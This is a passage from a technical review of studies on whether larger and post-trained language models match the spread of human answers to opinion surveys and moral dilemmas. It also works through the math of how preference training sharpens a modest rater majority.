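The divergence fell steadily as compute rose, and a straight-line trend on logarithmic scales accounted for 85% of the variation. Because the architecture and the corpus stayed the same, this is good evidence that more pre-training can bring a small base model closer to survey answers. The result surprised Ziems and colleagues because web text often lacks the cultural context behind such answers.

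The trend was tighter for choices in psychology experiments (0.97) and similar for predicting how Americans' lives would change between survey waves (0.88). But models with better average scores did not always behave more like humans. The researchers expected scale alone to bring no improvement in about a third of the psychology tasks, and greater scale did not bring models closer to human biases such as risk aversion.

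### Canada, Pakistan and the supply of text

The controlled models were small, so Ziems and colleagues also tested 35 open base models with 500 million to 70 billion parameters. These came from several developers and differed in training text, architecture and release date as well as size. The researchers combined each model's scores on tests of knowledge, reasoning, common sense, mathematics and programming into a single measure of general ability. They then checked how well this measure predicted how closely a model matched each place's survey answers.

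In Canada, general ability accounted for 60% of the variation in how accurately models predicted people's answers, compared with 8% in Myanmar and 6.4% in Pakistan. Models that did better on common-sense tests tended to be closer to Canadians' answers, while programming ability was a much weaker guide. These percentages measure how closely ability and accuracy go together, not how accurate the models are. The relationship could be weak in a country because every model predicts its people's answers about equally well.

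The researchers attribute the differences between places to how much text there is about each one. In a random sample of a billion tokens from the DCLM corpus, they counted mentions of ten large cities in each place, leaving out ambiguous names such as Hyderabad, a city in both India and Pakistan. Canadian cities appeared 27,107 times, Indian cities 12,601 times, Pakistani cities 3,627 times and cities in Myanmar 761 times. The relationship between ability and closeness was generally stronger for places with more mentions (rank correlation 0.8).

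This supports the explanation but leaves much uncertain. The published counts cover only eight places. Pakistan's cities appeared nearly five times as often as Myanmar's, yet the relationship was slightly weaker for Pakistan. Counts of city names are also a rough guide to opinion, because an English-language article about Karachi may not include any of its residents' views. The counts do show that countries don't appear in the text in proportion to their populations. Canadian cities appeared more than twice as often as Indian ones, although India has about 35 times as many people.

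Even the best open models did not match opinion very closely. Their lowest average divergence was 0.23 in India and 0.48 in Myanmar, which Ziems and colleagues call a significant distortion. If 55% of people agree with a statement, a model that gives "agree" a little over 80% has a divergence of about 0.23, and one that gives it about 90% has a divergence of about 0.48. The errors aren't necessarily due to overconfidence, because KL divergence also penalises answers that are too evenly spread. India's lower figure also doesn't establish that models represent Indians better. Liu and colleagues' Mongolian example showed that a population is easy to match when its answers are spread almost evenly across the options, and neither country's figure is reported alongside the divergence of a uniform guess.

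### Would 83 times the compute be enough?

Ziems and colleagues suggest that scale alone could bring these divergences close to zero. For Myanmar, they estimate that this would take as little as 83 times the compute. They start from the best open model's divergence of 0.48 and assume that it falls by 0.25 with each tenfold increase in compute, which is the slope from the controlled suite. Dividing 0.48 by 0.25 gives 1.92 tenfold increases, and 10^1.92 is about 83.

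This calculation assumes that the divergence falls by 0.25 with every tenfold increase in compute. But the scaling law that the paper states is a power law, in which the logarithm of the divergence falls in a straight line. If −0.25 is the slope of that law, each tenfold increase multiplies the divergence by 10^−0.25, or about 0.56. The two assumptions give similar results at first and then separate:

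| Compute relative to the starting model | Divergence if it falls by 0.25 per tenfold increase | Divergence under a power law with slope −0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 10× | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| 83× | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| 1,000× | −0.27 | 0.09 |
| 10,000× | −0.52 | 0.05 |

The straight-line extrapolation can't hold for long, because KL divergence is never negative. Under the power law, 83 times the compute would cut the divergence by about two thirds. Reducing it to 0.05 would take about 8,500 times the compute, and no amount of compute would bring it to zero.

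The calculation also takes its slope from the controlled suite, which stops at 10^20 operations, and its starting point from the open models, some of which used far more. Yi 1.5 34B, for example, has 34 billion parameters and was trained on 3.6 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, that is about 7 × 10^23 operations, or 7,000 times the top of the controlled range. Compute accounted for 90% of the variation in Myanmar's divergence in the controlled suite, but general ability accounted for only 8% among the open models. The controlled suite's slope may therefore be a poor guide to what happens when developers scale up an open model.

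Ziems and colleagues defend long extrapolations by citing a scaling law that predicted the loss of a model 300 times beyond the largest one used to fit it, with an error of only 0.2%. But the divergence from a survey has sources of error that more compute can't remove, such as the gap between text and population and sampling noise in the human data. With n respondents and k options, a sample's KL divergence from the true distribution averages about (k − 1)/(2n) in natural-log units. For 30 people, this is 0.05 with four options and 0.15 with a ten-point scale. A model that gave exactly the right percentages for a group that small would still appear to be off by this much on average. Many groups are larger than 30, so the average floor is probably lower, though not zero. The researchers advise treating their extrapolations as rough indications of magnitude, and this caution applies to the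 83-fold figure more than to most.

### What the scaling study leaves out

Ziems and colleagues tested only base models, because post-training tends to reduce the variety of answers. They used only questions with fixed options, so their results don't cover advice or arguments in free text. They also warn that pre-training compute alone is unlikely to predict the performance of frontier reasoning models or models that can search for information. The open models they name date from 2024 or earlier, and the only one with 70 billion parameters is Llama 2.

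The main results also average over survey questions without separating the contested ones from the rest. The example prompt asks how important family is in the respondent's life, and in most countries the great majority choose "very important". A model could improve its average by becoming more confident on questions like this one, without improving on abortion or divorce. The fall in divergence is evidence that larger base models predict better overall, but not that they are less overconfident where people disagree.

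### Other comparisons across sizes

Larger models also did better in some other studies. Hu and colleagues found that scores on SimBench generally rose with model size. But the best base model they tested, with 32 billion parameters, scored only 15.9 on a scale where a uniform guess scores zero and the maximum is 100.

An earlier study, *Knowledge of cultural moral norms in large language models* (Ramezani and Xu, 2023), looked directly at moral questions. It gave models phrases such as "In [country] getting a divorce is" and compared the probabilities of endings such as "always justifiable" and "never justifiable". The correlation between the resulting scores and average ratings on 19 topics in 55 countries was 0.21 for a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters and 0.41 for GPT-3, with 175 billion. The GPT-3 version, text-davinci-002, had already received some post-training, so size was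 not the only difference. The comparison also used national averages, which don't show how divided people are.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that larger base models appeared less overconfident on census questions mostly because they had a weaker preference for certain answer letters. With the options in their usual order, the entropy of the models' answers rose steadily with size, from 110 million to 175 billion parameters. But the rise was much the same on every question, including sex, where the population splits almost evenly, and recent childbirth, where most people answer "no". When the researchers averaged over different orders of the options, the trend disappeared, and base models of every size gave nearly uniform answers.

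The same problem could affect the compute trend on the World Values Survey. The example prompt from Ziems and colleagues lists the options in survey order, so some of the improvement may come from weaker letter bias. A small model that favoured "A" would also look accurate in any country where most people choose the first option, which would hide the benefit of greater size there. Their prompts improve on the census test by describing the respondent in detail, which gives a larger model information it can use to tell groups apart. Repeating the evaluation with shuffled options would show how much of the trend remains.

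One way to avoid letter bias is to remove the answer options. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) had base models complete an interview by answering in their own words, 100 times per question. The 59 questions came from a 2019 Pew survey on economic inequality. A second model matched each reply to one of four survey options, agreeing with a human annotator 74% of the time. The paper compared the replies with the answers of the American public and six groups within it.

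Greater size did not help in this test. The average total variation distance from people's answers was 0.248 for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model, 0.274 for the 32-billion-parameter one, and 0.271 for a uniform guess. On the Wasserstein distance, both models clearly beat the uniform guess, but the smaller one was again slightly closer to people's answers. In a separate test that used option letters, Grief-Albert and colleagues compared Qwen3 base models from 600 million to 14 billion parameters. The 8-billion-parameter model did best. The largest did little better than a uniform guess, and the researchers suspect position bias was the reason.

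These results don't refute the trend in the controlled suite. The difference between the two Olmo models is small, and the questions cover one topic in one country. Even the smaller Olmo model used more than a thousand times as much compute as the largest models in the suite. Models may improve quickly with scale until they can follow the question, then more slowly or not at all.

The larger Olmo model did better when Grief-Albert and colleagues asked for percentages. The average distance between its estimated distribution and people's answers was 0.223, compared with 0.278 for the smaller model. The 32-billion-parameter model estimated how divided Americans were more accurately than the 7-billion-parameter one, but it matched people's answers no more closely when it answered as a respondent.

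## Do larger assistant models commit more firmly where people are divided?

People who want moral advice nearly always ask a post-trained assistant, not a base model. Studies of assistants usually make the model choose between two actions and measure its decisiveness, meaning how far its choice probabilities are from an even split. Larger assistants tend to be more decisive, partly because they answer more consistently when researchers reword a question or swap its options, which a model can do without being any surer of the answer. Studies that also survey people find that when the public is divided, most assistants, including small ones, are far more one-sided.

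### Moral dilemmas in six wordings

*Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) gave 28 models a survey called MoralChoice. The survey contains 680 hard dilemmas, in which neither action is clearly better, and 687 easy ones, such as whether to stop for a pedestrian. At least one option in each hard dilemma breaks a common moral rule, such as "do not kill" or "do not deceive". In one, a terminally ill mother in constant pain asks her child to help her die, and the model has to assist or refuse.

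A model's choice can depend on the wording, so the researchers asked each question in six forms. They used three templates, which asked for a letter, for the chosen action in full, or for a comparison of the two actions, and they presented the actions in both orders. For the hard dilemmas they collected ten replies to each form at a temperature of 1. If p_z(a) is the share of replies to form z that choose action a, the marginal action likelihood is the average over the forms:

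p̄(a) = (1/6) Σ_z p_z(a)

When this average is close to 50%, the model looks undecided. Scherrer and colleagues separated two possible reasons. A model may give varied replies to the same form, which they measured by the average entropy within forms. Or it may give steady replies that change from one form to another, which they measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence between forms. When every form has equal weight, these quantities add up exactly:

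entropy of p̄ = average entropy within forms + divergence between forms

Suppose one model answers the parental-care question at random, with equal odds for each option, and another always picks whichever option comes first. Averaged over forms, both split 50/50 and have a total entropy of 1 bit. This is all entropy within forms for the random model and all divergence between forms for the other, which gives the same answer every time the question is asked in the same words.

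Most of the 28 models were undecided on the hard dilemmas, but seven had an average entropy of about 0.7 bits, equivalent to a split of roughly 80/20. These seven tended to be the large models in their families, and included GPT-4, GPT-3.5, two early Claude models and a Google model based on PaLM 2. GPT-4, the two Claude models and the PaLM 2 model also agreed closely with one another. All four gave at least a 75% probability to refusing to help the mother die.

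Small models could look undecided for either reason. On the easy dilemmas, three OpenAI models with an estimated 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters were fairly certain within each form but inconsistent between forms. Small models from Google and BigScience, a research collaboration, were consistent between forms but uncertain within them.

The survey can't establish whether the seven decisive models were overconfident, because the researchers did not measure how people would divide on the hard dilemmas. The models also differed in training, not only in size. Most of the large commercial ones had been trained on human preferences, while most of the open ones had only been instruction-tuned on academic tasks. Scherrer and colleagues suspected that the preference training had made the commercial models decisive.

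### Newer models on the same dilemmas

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested 22 newer post-trained models on these dilemmas. They kept only dilemmas in which exactly one action broke the rule and again collected 60 replies to each, ten for each of the six forms. The results were quite different from those of 2023. Most models had a clear preference on most dilemmas, and 19 of the 22 usually preferred the action that followed the rule.

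For their comparison of sizes, Sauter and Schirmer used 108 dilemmas and counted how often a model's average choice fell between 40% and 60%. Seven of the 22 models are proprietary ones whose sizes OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish, which leaves 15:

| Parameters | Number of models | Near-even choices |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 billion | 11 | 17.0% |
| 10 to 100 billion | 2 | 5.6% |
| Over 100 billion | 2 | 6.5% |

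The smallest models were near even about three times as often as the others, but the rate did not fall further above 10 billion parameters. The two upper groups differ by only one dilemma out of 108, since 5.6% is six dilemmas and 6.5% is seven. The two models above 100 billion parameters are DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-V3.1, successive versions with the same 671 billion parameters, so the last row is weak evidence about large models in general. The proprietary models averaged 5.8%.

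Parameter count doesn't explain the differences among small models either. Three older models, each with 7 billion parameters and 2 to 3 trillion tokens of training text, were near even on 27.5% of dilemmas. Two Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters and about 36 trillion tokens, were near even on only 6.5%, the same as the far larger DeepSeek models. Training compute fits better. Judging by parameters and tokens, the larger Qwen3 model used about 20 times as much compute as Llama-2-7B, one of the three older models. But the Qwen3 models are also newer and had different post-training, and either could be the reason.

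Sauter and Schirmer also asked 132 people, mostly Europeans under 35, about 20 of the dilemmas. Each person saw one of four versions of a dilemma, so about 33 people judged each version. On 60% of the dilemmas in their original form, between 30% and 70% of people chose to break the rule. The GPT and Claude 4.5 models fell within that range on at most 20% of them. Llama-2-7B and an early 7-billion-parameter Mistral model fell within it about as often as people did, but often on different dilemmas. When choices were sorted into "break the rule", "near even" and "follow the rule", these two models matched people on only 30% to 35% of the dilemmas, about as often as random guessing would. The researchers therefore attribute the small models' indecision to noise.

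A model that chooses firmly in one version of a dilemma may also choose differently when the facts change. In one scenario, the only way to save a group of hostages is to kill the gang's leader. Other versions spelled out the further deaths this would prevent, described the hostages' screams, or made the hostages the reader's own family. Nearly all the models became more likely to break the rule, usually by 5 to 15 percentage points. Replacing a stranger with a relative or friend raised the probability of breaking the rule by about 3 points in models under 10 billion parameters and 11 points in the two DeepSeek models. Among people, who answered a smaller set of dilemmas, it rose by 12 points. The larger models were more decisive about the facts they had and also more responsive when a morally relevant fact changed.

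### Choosing between 500 outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied preferences more broadly. They wrote 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and asked 23 models to choose between pairs of them. They presented each pair in both orders, usually collecting ten replies per order. More capable models, as measured by accuracy on the general-knowledge exam MMLU, chose the same outcome more reliably, so their preferences were stronger on average.

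The researchers then tried to explain each model's choices with a single ranking. In their statistical model, an outcome x has a value that varies from one occasion to the next, following a normal distribution with mean μ_x and variance σ_x². The probability that the model prefers x to y is:

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A probability near 100% can come from a large gap between the two means or from very little variation around them. If the means are 0.2 apart and both standard deviations are 1, the model picks x about 56% of the time. If the gap stays the same but the standard deviations shrink to 0.1, it picks x about 92% of the time. A choice probability therefore doesn't show whether the model has a strong preference or a slight one that it applies very reliably.

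Preference cycles are a further test. A model has a cycle if it prefers a parrot to a car, a car to a holiday, and a holiday to a parrot. Three pairwise choices have eight possible outcomes, two of which are cycles, so a model that chose at random would produce a cycle 25% of the time. So would a model with firm but arbitrary preferences for each pair. Mazeika and colleagues found a rate below 1% in the largest models they tested. Confidence alone could not explain so low a rate, so these models' choices must follow a fairly stable ranking.

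More capable models also had more similar rankings. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that overlapping training text explains this. If so, a user who switched to another large model would often find the same preference.

These results bear only indirectly on contested value questions. Many of the outcomes are not moral matters, and the study did not compare the strength of the models' preferences with a survey of people. One analysis covered 150 US policy proposals, but it compared the models with politicians simulated by a language model. A steady ranking could be appropriate where nearly everyone shares it, as with saving a child from a terminal illness, but far too confident on a question such as the death penalty.

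### Advice on questions that split people evenly

A fair test of overconfidence needs human answers to the same questions. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, collected them with a test called STAR, which turns statements from psychological questionnaires into requests for advice, each with two possible actions. For example, a manager whose team fears layoffs asks whether to admit to being afraid too or to stay composed. Ten people, mostly from the United States and Britain, judged which action was better in each of 2,262 requests. Each of 25 models then replied to every request 20 times at a temperature of 1, and another model recorded which action each reply recommended.

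The researchers measured agreement as the share of replies on the more common side, which runs from 50% for an even split to 100%. Where the ten people split evenly, more than 91% of a model's replies took the same side on average. Different models also tended to take the same side as each other. When the researchers pooled one reply from each of ten models, all from different series, agreement never fell below 83%.

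Chance inflates agreement in small samples, but replies chosen by coin toss would average only about 59% agreement with 20 replies and 62% with ten. The human data are noisier. If 70% of the public preferred one action, a sample of ten people would split five to five about 10% of the time, so some requests that look evenly divided are not. If the goal is to match the human distribution, 91% agreement would be too high for those requests as well.

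Taubenfeld and colleagues told the models to recommend exactly one action in no more than two sentences, because most tended to hedge otherwise. The results therefore show which side a model takes when a user insists on an answer. The researchers call the comparison a diagnosis and leave open whether an assistant's advice should vary.

Size made the clearest difference on requests where people agreed. The researchers compared models under 25 billion parameters with a second group of proprietary models and open models of at least 120 billion. When eight of the ten people chose the same action, many of the smaller models sided with them only slightly more often than chance, while the second group did so a little over 80% of the time. Even the strongest models made some odd choices. When someone had five minutes to book a bargain trip to Iceland and had not yet checked their savings or work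 schedule, everyone surveyed advised waiting, but Grok 4 advised booking at once.

On requests that divided people evenly, all 25 models answered much more uniformly than people did. Many differed from the human split by nearly the maximum possible 50 points. Larger models were better at finding the side most people favored, but they still took a side when people had no majority.

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) found a similar mismatch in real disputes. Its Moral Dilemma Dataset contains 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. One person, for instance, had refused to pay for a brother's graduate degree. The researchers had a model rewrite each post in neutral terms so that the tested models would be less likely to recognise it from their training text. They asked ten models for as many judgments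 of each dilemma as people had given, about 32 on average.

The models came close to the human split when nearly everyone agreed, and the gap widened as agreement fell. Where people were almost evenly divided, the GPT models were off by about 34 percentage points, so a question that split people 50/50 would split the models roughly 84/16. Pooling the judgments of all ten models reduced the gap only to about 30 points, so the models' leanings did not cancel out. Telling a model to answer as a forum member of a particular age and gender did not close the gap either.

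The models' reasons were also less varied. Russo and colleagues sorted the values that people and models cited into 60 categories. The ten most common categories made up 82% of the models' mentions and 35% of people's. Autonomy accounted for 22% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. A user who asked a model to explain its judgment would therefore get a smaller range of moral considerations than the forum would offer. The forum's members are not a representative sample of the public, though, since they write in English and have chosen to comment on strangers' disputes.

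By contrast, *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025), an earlier study of the same forum, found that models often disagreed with each other, though each was fairly consistent with itself. The study gave seven models more than 10,000 posts. In one post, a woman had refused to buy emergency contraception for her anxious sister, and the seven models returned four different verdicts.

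The two sets of findings may be compatible. Sachdeva and van Nuenen allowed five verdicts, including "no one is at fault" and "everyone is at fault", which gave models more ways to disagree than they had in STAR. Their models were also older, and three had only 7 billion parameters, whereas the ten that Taubenfeld and colleagues pooled were all proprietary or very large. Newer and larger models may agree more with one another, as the converging rankings in Mazeika and colleagues' study suggest. No one has yet given both sets of models the same questions and answer options.

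### Closer to people on average

One large study of scale seems to give a more encouraging result. In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2026) tested 75 model configurations, with 270 million to an estimated 1 trillion parameters, on dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that gathered 40 million decisions from around the world about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. The dilemmas vary nine factors, such as the people's ages, how many there are, and whether they are crossing legally.

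For each factor, Takemoto calculated how much it changed the probability of sparing someone, averaged over thousands of dilemmas. This gives every model a profile of nine numbers. The distance D between a model's profile and the human one fell with the number of parameters S:

D ∝ S^(−0.10)

Under this law, a model with ten times as many parameters is about 21% closer to people, and halving the distance takes about 1,000 times as many. Size accounted for half of the variation between models, and the trend held after controlling for model family. Release date added nothing once size was included, though 95% of the models came out in 2024 or 2025. Models that reasoned before answering were also closer to people, especially among smaller models.

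A model can match the average effect of each factor without matching how people divide on each dilemma. Suppose that in every dilemma involving a young and an old person, 75% of people spare the young one. A model might spare the young person every time in three quarters of these dilemmas and the old person every time in the rest. If the dilemmas where it spares the old person are unrelated to the other eight factors, its profile will match the human one perfectly. But because its choice in each dilemma is completely one-sided, its total variation distance from people is 0.25 where it spares the young person and 0.75 where it spares the old one, for an average of 0.375.

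Takemoto also found that larger models lay closer to the trend line, and interpreted this as greater reliability. But this too describes differences between models, not how often one model would change its answer to the same dilemma. Takemoto's scaling law is therefore compatible with larger models being more, less or equally overconfident on the dilemmas that divide people.

### Firmer, or only more consistent?

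The figures from Sauter and Schirmer and from Mazeika and colleagues measure how one-sided a model's choices are, but both average over the order of the options. As the coin-tossing example showed, a model that chooses by position will look undecided after averaging. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found such biases in every model they tested, especially small ones. *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* (Dillion, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also cites recent benchmarks in which larger models were generally less sensitive to wording and formatting. Larger models' greater consistency would therefore produce some of the trend by itself.

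The effect could be large. Suppose two models are equally certain under any single wording, but the smaller one's answer depends on option order in a tenth of the dilemmas. Those dilemmas will all count as near even, raising the smaller model's near-even total by about ten percentage points. In Sauter and Schirmer's comparison, the groups of smallest and largest models differed by 10.5 points.

Mazeika and colleagues interpret always picking the same letter, whichever order the options appear in, as a model's way of expressing indifference when the prompt doesn't allow a tie. Offered $3,000 or a car, GPT-4o chose option A in both orders. It consistently chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000, so it may have been nearly indifferent between the car and $3,000. They found that rankings predicted models' choices better when they averaged the two orders and treated same-letter answers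 as ties.

The car example is good evidence about GPT-4o, but the better predictions support the general claim less strongly. Averaging would improve them whether a model was indifferent or had failed to compare the outcomes, because in both cases it removes choices that depended only on position. For small models, failure to compare seems at least as likely as indifference. MMLU, the measure of capability, is also a multiple-choice exam with lettered options, so a model that relies heavily on one letter would score badly on it and also look indifferent between outcomes. Some of the correlation between capability and confidence may come from this shared format.

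Refusals also affect the MoralChoice results. When a model gives no valid answer to a dilemma under one of the templates, Sauter and Schirmer assign that template a probability of 0.5, following Scherrer and colleagues. A model that refused under every template would therefore score exactly 0.5 and count as near even, although it had made no choice. This matters most for Llama-2-7B, which refused or gave invalid answers far more often than the other models, most of which did so less than 5% of the time.

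The rule probably has little effect on the comparison between model sizes. If a model firmly follows the moral rule under two of the three templates and refuses under the third, its average probability of breaking it is about 17%, well outside the near-even range. Llama-2-7B was also one of the three older models that had similar results and averaged 27.5%, so leaving it out would lower the average for the smallest models only from 17% to about 16%.

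The smallest models therefore do make more near-even choices than the rest, but it is uncertain how much of the difference comes from greater certainty in the larger models. Reporting the entropy within each wording separately for each model size would help to settle this. Greater consistency could account for a good part of the difference, since the small OpenAI models of 2023 were already fairly certain within each wording of the easy dilemmas. Consistency still matters to users, because a small model that follows option order will give different advice to two people who describe the same dilemma with the options in a different order.

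STAR has the opposite weakness, because it asks for advice in only one wording, with the two actions in a fixed order. A model that always recommended the first action would appear completely decided. Some of the 91% agreement could come from such habits, particularly in small models that barely beat chance at picking the popular action when most people agreed. The 83% agreement between large models is harder to explain this way, because those models usually picked the popular action when there was one.

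The survey by Sauter and Schirmer is small, but it avoids this problem by averaging the models' choices over both option orders. Averaging can only make a model that follows option order look less decisive. The GPT and Claude 4.5 models still fell within the 30% to 70% range on no more than a fifth of the dilemmas, compared with three fifths for people, so these assistants are more one-sided than the people surveyed.

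It is much less clear whether their size is responsible. Other developers built OpenHermes-2.5 and Zephyr from the same 7-billion-parameter base model as Mistral's own assistant, and both gave near-even answers less often than Mistral's. All three have the same size and pre-training, so the difference must come from post-training.

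## What does post-training do to the spread of answers?

Post-training usually concentrates a model's answers to contested value questions. Base models tend to spread their answers more widely than people do, but after post-training the spread tends to be narrower than people's. A simple formula explains how training on human preferences can turn a modest majority among raters into a near-certain answer. But in the most detailed comparison of training stages, most of the variety disappeared before preference training, when the model learned to imitate example replies.

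### Early findings

Perez and colleagues (2022) tested models on contentious statements and questions that other language models had written. According to *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, this and similar work found that models trained on human feedback often took left-leaning positions, and that models expressed strong views on subjects such as gun rights. Because these tests compare a model with the typical view of a political group, they can show which side the model takes, but not whether it is more one-sided than the group.

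*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* compared whole distributions of answers, using four base models and five feedback-trained models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. On its alignment scale, where 1 is a perfect match, the base model davinci scored 0.79 with political moderates and the feedback-trained text-davinci-003 scored 0.71. Text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option, and it expressed approval of Joe Biden more than 99% of the time.

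The researchers also made a sharpened version of each political group's answers, with most of the weight on the most popular option. On contentious topics, text-davinci-003 resembled the sharpened views of liberals and moderates more than their actual views. It gave these groups' most common answers but left out the disagreement within each group.

The base models' higher scores don't show that they had better information about the public. The small base model ada scored 0.82 with moderates, ahead of the much larger davinci, more likely because ada's answers were flatter. Flat answers can score well with any divided population.

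In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) defined a model as having distributional pluralism if it gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. They argued that standard post-training can reduce this, and tested several base models and their post-trained versions on 741 GlobalOpinionQA questions. These are some of the results for the United States, where people's answers had an average entropy of 0.99. The distance is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is lower for a closer match.

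| Model | Entropy, base | Entropy, post-trained | Distance from Americans, base | Distance from Americans, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1.20 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Llama 2 13B | 1.19 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| Gemma 7B | 1.40 | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| GPT-3 family | 1.24 | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.42 |

All four base models spread their answers more than Americans did, and all four post-trained models spread theirs less. Each post-trained model's answers also differed more than its base model's from those of the public in Japan, the United States and Germany. The GPT-3 comparison is the least certain, because OpenAI had withdrawn the original models and the researchers could not confirm that one substitute was the post-trained version of the other. That pair was the only exception to the pattern on a personality questionnaire.

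Sorensen and colleagues also shuffled each model's probabilities among the answer options, which keeps the entropy the same but destroys any information about which options are popular. Shuffling raised Llama 2 13B's distance from Americans' answers by 0.14 both before post-training (from 0.37 to 0.51) and after it (from 0.53 to 0.67). The post-trained model was therefore 0.16 further away than the base model with or without shuffling, and Gemma's results follow the same pattern. Post-training seems to have worsened the match by concentrating these models' answers, not by removing information about which answers people favour.

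Answers can be concentrated without being one-sided. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) sorted free-text replies to yes-or-no questions into "yes", "no" and "both". Llama 2's base model mostly answered "yes" or "no", while the chat version gave many more "both" replies, and its replies to the same question varied less. A survey question that offers only "agree" and "disagree" would not detect this, because it forces a model that nearly always describes both sides to pick one.

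### How a modest preference becomes a firm answer

Training on human preferences starts with comparisons. Raters see two replies to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers then fit a reward, which is a number for each reply, so that the difference between two rewards predicts how often raters prefer one reply to the other. In the usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that raters prefer reply 1 to reply 2 is:

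P(1 over 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

If 60% of raters prefer the first reply, the fitted gap r₁ − r₂ is ln(0.6/0.4), or ln 1.5, which is about 0.41.

Next, the developers adjust the model to earn a high reward, with a penalty for moving away from where it started. If π₀(y) is the starting probability of reply y and π(y) is the new one, training aims to maximise:

Σ π(y) r(y) − b Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y))

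The first sum is the average reward. The second is the KL divergence of the new model from the starting one, and b sets the strength of the penalty.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short proof of the solution. The probabilities have to add up to 1, so the proof adds a constant λ to enforce this, then sets the slope with respect to each π(y) to zero:

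r(y) − b(log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1) + λ = 0

Rearranging gives log π(y) = log π₀(y) + r(y)/b + a constant, and therefore:

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/b)

Optimal post-training multiplies each reply's starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the reply's reward. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) shows that this is the only optimum and that it has the same form as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution in physics.

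Suppose a base model agrees 55% of the time that adult children have a duty to care for their parents, and 60% of raters prefer the reply that agrees. With a penalty b, training multiplies the model's 55-to-45 odds of agreeing by 1.5^(1/b). If b = 1, the factor is 1.5, and the model agrees about 65% of the time. If b = 0.1, the factor is 1.5^10, or about 58, and the model agrees about 98.6% of the time. The table shows the results for other penalties and rater majorities.

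| Penalty strength b | 51% of raters prefer "agree" | 60% prefer it | 80% prefer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 60% | 71% |
| 1 | 56% | 65% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 73% | 95% |
| 0.1 | 65% | 98.6% | over 99.9% |

With a weak penalty, the starting model's leaning has little effect on the result. Had it leaned the other way, at 45/55, it would still agree 97.9% of the time after training with b = 0.1. A stronger penalty can prevent preference training from exaggerating a majority. With b = 2, the trained model in this example agrees 60% of the time, as often as the raters. If the raters were evenly split, both rewards would be equal and the model would stay at 55/45 whatever the value of b.

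The penalty strength works much like sampling temperature. If the starting model is evenly split, training with penalty b gives it the raters' split, adjusted to temperature b. At b = 1 the model reproduces their 60/40 split, and at lower values it sharpens the split, giving the majority answer more than 60%. This could explain why text-davinci-003 resembled a sharpened version of some groups' opinions, but checking that explanation would require knowing who OpenAI's raters were and what penalty it used.

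The same formula can concentrate answers on a balanced reply. Suppose a model agrees 50% of the time, disagrees 40% of the time and describes both sides 10% of the time. If 60% of raters prefer the balanced reply to either of the others, training with b = 0.1 raises the balanced reply's share to about 87%. The remaining 13% is still split five to four between agreement and disagreement. Something similar may have happened to Llama 2's chat version.

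### What real training adds

The formula assumes that the reward accurately records how raters divide, but developers often have only one comparison for each prompt. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method, fits the model's probabilities directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward. If the same reply always wins, the Bradley–Terry formula fits best when the reward gap is infinite, and no finite penalty can preserve the losing reply. Training stops well before the gap becomes infinite, and comparisons on similar prompts may narrow it. But a 60/40 split among raters can influence the model only if the data include the minority's choices.

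Raters also judge more than the opinion in a reply. If they choose replies for being longer or more polite, and both opinions appear equally often in such replies, the two opinions will receive nearly the same reward. Training will then narrow the range of styles but leave the split between opinions mostly unchanged.

Some developers use no penalty. In the formula, as b approaches zero, all the probability moves to the reply with the highest reward, however small its lead. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward is what pushes a model towards a single outcome, and that the penalty only opposes this. Developers therefore have to tune the penalty carefully.

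A model may also be unable to reach the ideal solution. Suppose a grader accepts several different replies and rewards them equally. With a very weak penalty for departing from the starting model, the ideal solution would keep all the acceptable replies in their original proportions. But a neural network can't represent every distribution over long texts, and its nearest approximation may still produce some unacceptable replies. A model that always gives the same acceptable reply, however, earns the full reward. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that as the penalty weakens, any advantage in reward eventually outweighs closeness to the starting model, so training tends towards a few replies. The paper presents this as a qualitative prediction. If it holds, a grader that accepted both sides of a moral question could still produce a model that argues only one.

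### SimBench

Hu and colleagues compared base and post-trained models on a much larger scale than the early studies. Their benchmark, SimBench, combines 20 datasets with participants from more than 130 countries. It includes opinion surveys, moral dilemmas, choices between lotteries, personality tests and ratings of jokes, so only some of the questions concern contested values. The 45 models ranged from half a billion to 405 billion parameters.

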